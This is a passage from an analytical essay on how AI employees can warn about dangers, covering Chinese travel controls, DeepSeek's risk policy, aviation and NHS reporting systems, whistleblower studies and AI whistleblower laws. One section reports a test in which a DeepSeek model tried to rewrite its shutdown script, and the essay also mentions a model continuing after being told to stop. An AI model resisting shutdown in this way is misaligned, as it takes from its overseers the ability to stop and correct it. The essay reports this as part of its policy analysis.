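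The official aim is to protect travellers' rights and safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). According to the earlier press reports, officials specifically feared that researchers would leak information, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, or that a foreign government would detain executives to gain diplomatic leverage. They had some grounds for this, since Canada detained Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at the request of the United States, and Meta tried to buy Manus.

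China had also restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies before it extended the restrictions to private AI companies, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). None of these accounts suggests that officials introduced the controls to stop safety warnings.

### How closing off exit could affect warnings

A rule meant to protect technology can also change what an employee expects to happen if she speaks. Suppose the engineer at the ordinary firm in the first section worked in China. The left side of her model was 12 and C was 6, so she spoke. She now sees a 10% chance that she will lose permission to travel if she gives a warning, and she would give up 30 months' pay to keep it. This raises C from 6 to 9, which is still below 12, so she speaks. But if her husband and daughter would lose permission too, she might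 give up 70 months' pay to keep it for all three of them. C would then rise from 6 to 13, and she would keep quiet.

No public report describes officials refusing anyone permission to travel for raising a safety warning. The engineer may still worry that it could happen to her, particularly if nobody has told her how officials decide.

The controls could also limit whom a Chinese engineer can tell. Many of the American critics spoke after resigning, and the dismissed OpenAI researchers had worked with outside evaluators. If she sent a detailed test result to a foreign evaluator, even just for a second opinion, she might be exporting restricted technology. Resigning first would not solve this, because the rules apply to citizens, not just employees.

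On the other hand, the controls could lead to more warnings if Schoppa is right that people speak up more when leaving is harder. The engineer can also still move to another Chinese developer, so her managers could lose her. The Ukrainian site Internetua (2026) quotes Bloomberg as reporting that leading AI engineers are regarded as strategic assets, so an employer may hesitate to punish one.

Bloomberg also suggested that ambitious specialists may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. If those who most value their independence leave before they have access to anything sensitive, Chinese companies may lose some likely critics.

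### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

DeepSeek has seldom appeared in public since Liang met Xi. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) reports that the company skipped nearly all the major technology conferences that followed. On 7 November 2025, however, it sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where he said he was pessimistic about AI's future impact on humanity (*DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves*, RTHK, 2025).

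TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* quotes him reasoning that AI would help people in the near term, start replacing some of their work within five to ten years, and perhaps take over most of it within ten to twenty. Technology companies would then have to act as "defenders", he said. He also wanted companies to disclose which professions were likely to disappear, according to DigiTimes' *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability*.

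Thorbecke writes that this came close to a topic Beijing had spent years trying to suppress. The speech is therefore evidence that employees of a Chinese national symbol may do more than praise the technology in public. But Chen was describing the future of a whole industry. He did not report a fault in a DeepSeek model, and nobody had to postpone a release because of what he said. His employer had also chosen to send him, and he shared the stage with the heads of five other celebrated companies.

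Senior Chinese scientists have spoken publicly about more extreme dangers. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, signed a statement in Beijing with other Chinese and Western researchers. It called for limits on AI, including a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. The signatories used their own names, but they too warned about AI in general. A famous professor also risks less by signing such a statement than a junior employee does by questioning her company's next release.

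### A shutdown test and a missing policy

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, made a much more specific criticism in late November 2026. It found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safety filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This resembles the engineer's test result in the first section, where a model carried on after being told to stop.

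The higher figure matters because people can download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers without the filters on its website. Concordia was still able to publish this result about a month after the American ban, when critics could have accused it of helping Washington.

Concordia, an outside organisation, also influenced the company it criticised. On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy, which drew on a safety framework that Concordia had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The 12-page policy appeared about a week after the test, but it probably took longer than that to prepare, so the test may not have prompted it.

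The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area it places a model in one of three levels:

| Level | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek must do before releasing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model whose weights are public | Complete the usual safety assessments |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the risks further, reduce them and get approval |
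| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Document a sufficient safety margin as well |

Under DeepSeek's risk management policy, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights at the two higher levels. Its members come from management, safety, legal, product and other teams (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The policy also requires DeepSeek to test models without the filters, as Concordia did.

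The levels depend partly on what competitors have released. If a rival publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming safer. This makes some sense for cyberattacks, because a criminal who can already download a better tool gains little from a weaker one. It makes less sense for loss of control, since a model that resists shutdown can cause trouble even if another model resists more. An engineer worried about loss of control would have to argue for a delay that the comparison with rivals didn't require.

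On 4 December the Chinese news site Guancha noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the document or may have published it too early, or somebody may have objected to its contents. The removal alone does not show that the company abandoned the policy.

### The anonymous allegations about Huawei's Pangu model

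The accusations against Huawei in July 2025 were as specific as Concordia's, but the accusers were anonymous. A group calling itself HonestAGI analysed Pangu Pro, a model that Huawei had recently released for download, and posted the results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group compared statistical patterns in the weights of several models and found that Pangu's closely resembled those of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It concluded that Huawei had adapted Alibaba's model instead of training its own from scratch.

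Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied this, saying it had developed and trained the model independently and had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. Someone claiming to work on Pangu posted a long account on GitHub accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as Huawei's.

Pangu mattered to national pride because Huawei had trained it on the company's own Ascend chips, which China hopes can replace American ones. As with Hwang's photographs, outsiders could examine the model's weights without the company's permission. But the weights were harder to interpret than a copied photograph, because two models' weights can have similar statistics if their designers made similar choices.

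The dispute was about honesty and credit, not danger. If the author really was an employee, it suggests that a person inside a celebrated Chinese company may be willing to accuse it in public. The author may have stayed anonymous for fear of the state, or for fear of losing a job or being sued. An engineer in California making the same accusation against her employer might well hide her name too.

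### Why so few internal warnings are public

Chen could speak under his own name about the future of work at a government-organised event, and Concordia could publish a fault in a particular model from outside the company. But the public record contains no confirmed case of a named employee of a Chinese AI developer warning about a danger in the employer's own model. This does not show that employees have no concerns or keep quiet about them, since they may often raise problems with their managers, who may fix them.

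Outsiders would hear less from China even if employees there were just as outspoken, for several reasons. DeepSeek had only about 130 employees in early 2025, so few people could have become whistleblowers. American reporters obtained internal OpenAI emails, whereas Chinese officials have sometimes told news organisations what not to investigate, as they reportedly did after the Wenzhou crash. A Chinese employee may also trust a foreign journalist less, or fear that talking to one could count as leaking technology.

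Suppose employees in each country give their managers 100 serious warnings in a year. If one in 20 American warnings reaches the press, readers will learn of about five. If one in 500 Chinese warnings does, there is an 82% chance that readers will learn of none.

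## Evidence on legal protection and reporting channels

An engineer who fears for her job might still report a danger if her employer could not identify her, or if a law stopped the employer from punishing her. Such protections lower C in the first section's model. They raise h, the chance that somebody acts, only if the report reaches someone with the power and will to act.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

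On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

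The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics or anyone else can report a hazard, including one they caused. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports. The FAA expected people to report more if the agency that punishes violations never learned their names. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure:

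1. The reporter fills in a form with a detachable strip for her name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the NTSB, with a copy of either to the FAA and the reporter's name attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it, keeping no copy. Until then, its analysts can contact the reporter with questions.
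4. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and send urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can act.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent her report within ten days, with the returned strip as proof. The ban on using reports is a federal regulation, but the waiver of penalties appears in an advisory circular without the force of law, so a future FAA could probably withdraw the waiver more easily.

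NASA also forbids its analysts to hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline. In 2021 the FAA wrote that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 250 reports. These figures are good evidence that people will report in large numbers when reporting is safe and brings them some benefit. The figures don't measure how many accidents the system has prevented, which NASA calls unknowable, or how many hazards people still keep to themselves.

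A copy of this system would protect an AI engineer less than it protects pilots. She has broken no rule, so a regulator's promise not to fine her doesn't help, and that promise does not bind her employer. She would have to rely on anonymity, which is harder to preserve in a small industry. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a confusing approach to an airport, but perhaps only five people have seen her test result.

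### Reports that did not lead to action

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA already had data showing repeated close encounters there between helicopters and planes. It had also failed to act on recommendations from local air traffic staff, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

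The Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, a news report on the board's hearing, explains how the FAA missed the pattern in thousands of close encounters. Several reporting systems had captured them, but the FAA mostly reviewed them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. The board also heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, lists the FAA's safety culture and its lack of proactive data analysis among the problems the investigation examined.

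American aviation probably has the best-known confidential reporting system in the world, yet aviation managers could still discourage reports and overlook the ones they received. NASA receives the confidential reports but does not verify them and cannot order changes. It passes hazards to authorities who decide what to do, so the regulator's attitude still matters even though it never sees who made the report. If air traffic managers worried about how one control tower looked, officials who have praised a national AI company may worry at least as much about how that company looks.

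### Speaking-up guardians in English hospitals

Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) can take concerns about patient safety or colleagues' behaviour, as well as suggestions for improvement, to a "Freedom to Speak Up" guardian. The National Guardian's Office trained and supported more than 1,500 of these guardians, according to its *Every Voice Counts* (2026).

A guardian can help someone who is unsure whether her concern is worth raising, and can ask later what happened to it. NASA cannot follow up in this way once it has returned the strip that identifies the reporter. But guardians work inside the organisation, and much depends on whether its managers respond constructively, as Nembhard and Edmondson stressed. A guardian who takes a nurse's concern to a manager may get only a token "Okay", as the flight engineer did from his captain over Portland.

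In a government-commissioned review of patient safety in July 2025, Penny Dash recommended disbanding the National Guardian's Office. She argued, in a passage quoted by the charity Patient Safety Learning, that other bodies could take over the office's responsibilities because guardians now existed across the health service. The government agreed and set the end of June 2026 as the closing date, according to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026). NHS England, which oversees the health service, took on support for guardians from July 2026. Hospitals and other providers became more responsible for their own arrangements, and the National Guardian's Office wrote that oversight would move to the regulator, the Care Quality Commission.

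Experts told the Health Service Journal (2026) that NHS England's takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. Five months is too short to test that prediction. The national contract for 2026/27 still requires guardians, but someone worried about a decision by NHS England may now have to seek confidential help from NHS England's own staff. The closure shows how easily a government can absorb an independent office into the organisation that staff may want to complain about, although it had nothing to do with national security.

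### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to people who reported wrongdoing. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence. For each case, they used interviews, press reports and academic work to answer dozens of questions.

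| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43–57% |
| Lost their jobs unjustly | 20–30% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The ranges allow for cases that the sources left unclear. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Many had hesitated because they feared retaliation or social disapproval, or doubted that anyone would act.

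The retaliation figure is unreliable. Even if the sample were representative, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A bigger problem is that the sample favours famous cases, and retaliation helps to make a whistleblower famous. Suppose that 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation. If 10% of those 200 become well known, but only 1% of the other 800 do, a list of famous cases will contain 20 people who suffered retaliation and eight who didn't. The retaliation rate on that list would be 71%, although the true rate was 20%. Beri and Baker acknowledge this bias, and point out that the sample also lacks anyone who stayed silent.

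Only two of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have been held back by worry about the effect on their organisation. This does not show that loyalty rarely silences people, because the sample could not include anyone who stayed silent out of loyalty.

The paper makes ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office, including that it accept anonymous tips, have enough staff to examine them, advise people who are unsure what they have found, and pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty. Payment has the strongest evidence behind it. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays 10–30% of the penalty, recovered more than $4 billion through its programme between 2010 and 2023. But whistleblowers would receive no payment if their employer had broken no law, because there would be no penalty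 to share.

### What the laws cover

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | European Union rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, including former staff and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law itself | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and "substantial and specific" dangers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
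| Whom they can tell | State and federal authorities, or people inside the company who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company who can act | The employer or authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not enacted by mid-October 2026, with no later report of passage | The AI Act's original timetable set August 2026 as the start |

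SB 53 sets a high bar for whistleblower protection. A danger counts as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify for protection (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

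Six senators from both parties introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees who won their cases would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. They could not sign away these rights in a contract.

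In June 2026 two of the senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Representative Jay Obernolte's draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* also has a section against retaliation.

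The European rules depend on a breach of the law, but European law forbids more than California law does. The AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A release that is lawful in California might therefore be a breach in Europe, which an employee there could report.

### Reporting a lawful but dangerous release

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company under intense pressure to match its rivals. Its evaluators find that users who bypass the new model's safeguards could have it carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds protections that its staff think anyone could easily defeat, then releases the model. Suppose this breaks no law and a researcher in California wants to report it.

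If the test results are ordinary confidential information, she currently has little protection. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 might not help either, because tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. She would have to argue that the attacks could kill or injure more than 50 people, and she would have to hold a job the law covers.

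The federal bill would give an employee a much better claim if she told her manager, a suitable agency or a member of Congress, but it would not protect her if she told a journalist. It also does not mention outside evaluators, with whom OpenAI's dismissed researchers had worked, or private auditors like those in the White House accord.

Even then, the protection might arrive too late to affect the release, since the engineer in the first section had three weeks. She would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if 180 days passed without a final decision.

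The model gives a rough idea of how strong such a law must be. At the developer that had become a national symbol, the engineer saw a 40% chance of losing 30 months' pay, so C was 12, and the left side was 6. Suppose a court could award her 24 of those months. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of proving retaliation, her expected loss falls from 30 months to 18 and C falls to 7.2, which is still above 6, so she keeps quiet. She speaks only if she puts her chance of winning above about 63%. A good law would also deter some employers from retaliating, which would lower C further. But retaliation is hard to prove when an employer can give another reason for a dismissal.

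Suppose the evaluators used secret details of weaknesses in the power grid, and the government has classified the results. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" and has no clause on classified information. Telling a manager who has the right clearance is probably lawful. Sending the same details to a congressional office that is not authorised to see them could be a crime, in which case the bill would not protect the evaluators. Going to the press would be even more dangerous. Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who are among Beri and Baker's 30 cases, both went to prison for leaking American secrets.

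Inspectors general can receive some classified complaints, but the researcher's right to file one would depend on her employer and contract. She could also write an unclassified note asking an official with clearance to contact her. But few officials would have both the clearance and the power to act, and some of them might work for the department that wants the model. Classification would therefore raise C and probably lower h. The EU's whistleblower directive would not solve the problem, because it leaves national rules on classified information in place.

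Copying the aviation reporting system could make matters worse for an AI researcher whose report includes classified details. NASA forwards reports of crimes with the reporter's name attached, so an AI version with the same rule might send her name to the Justice Department. NASA's practice of returning the identification strip to the reporter is more worth copying, because officials cannot demand a name that an office no longer has. The Japanese regulator had Kei Sugaoka's name and gave it to TEPCO.

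The people who receive warnings may also be bound to secrecy. *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration was considering a drastic expansion of non-disclosure agreements in federal agencies. If it did expand them, an official who passed on the researcher's concern might need protection too.

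### The case against broad protection

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees give valuable technical information to competitors without punishment. If the competitor is foreign, governments will see this as a security problem as well as a commercial one.

The federal bill protects disclosures only to people inside the company and to officials. Bullock and Arnold consider that sensible but accept that it probably leaves out reports to the media or watchdog groups, and fears about highly speculative harms. I think the limit is reasonable when the officials are independent of the company. It is much less satisfactory when they have staked their own reputations on the company's success, because the researcher may then have no protected way to reach anyone impartial.

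Security is also a reason to protect employees who speak up. The bill covers reports of lapses that could let a foreign entity steal advanced AI, so an employee who reports weak security can fairly say she is serving the country. If Packer and Chasteen's findings on loyal dissent apply here, her patriotic colleagues may support her.

Mistaken warnings are a more practical difficulty. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. The other tips were not necessarily false, since an award requires a successful penalty and cases take years. But staff still had to read them all, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the office had only 30 to 50 employees, which would mean roughly 500 to 800 tips each per year. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, but checking one puzzling test result could take an expert weeks.

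Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how many of them succeed. If companies expect punishment whether or not they follow the rules, they have less reason to follow them. An office that investigates properly can prevent this. The federal bill's standard of reasonable belief would also protect an engineer whose test turned out to be faulty. It should, because she often can't know whether she is right until someone with more access investigates.

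### What companies promise

Companies could offer protection without waiting for Congress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and the median was 18%. On governance, which includes a company's risk culture, the median was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most companies could have promised much more by adopting commitments their peers had already made.

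Some of the lowest scores were for having people an engineer might go to if her manager dismissed a concern. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may treat its staff better or worse than its policy suggests.

Some companies promised a reporting channel, such as Anthropic, whose 2025 policy let staff anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. Such a channel is less useful when the policy's commitments are weak. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, often without making clear who had the final decision. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, its executives can read an engineer's test result, release the model on schedule and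 still comply with the policy, so she has no breach to report.
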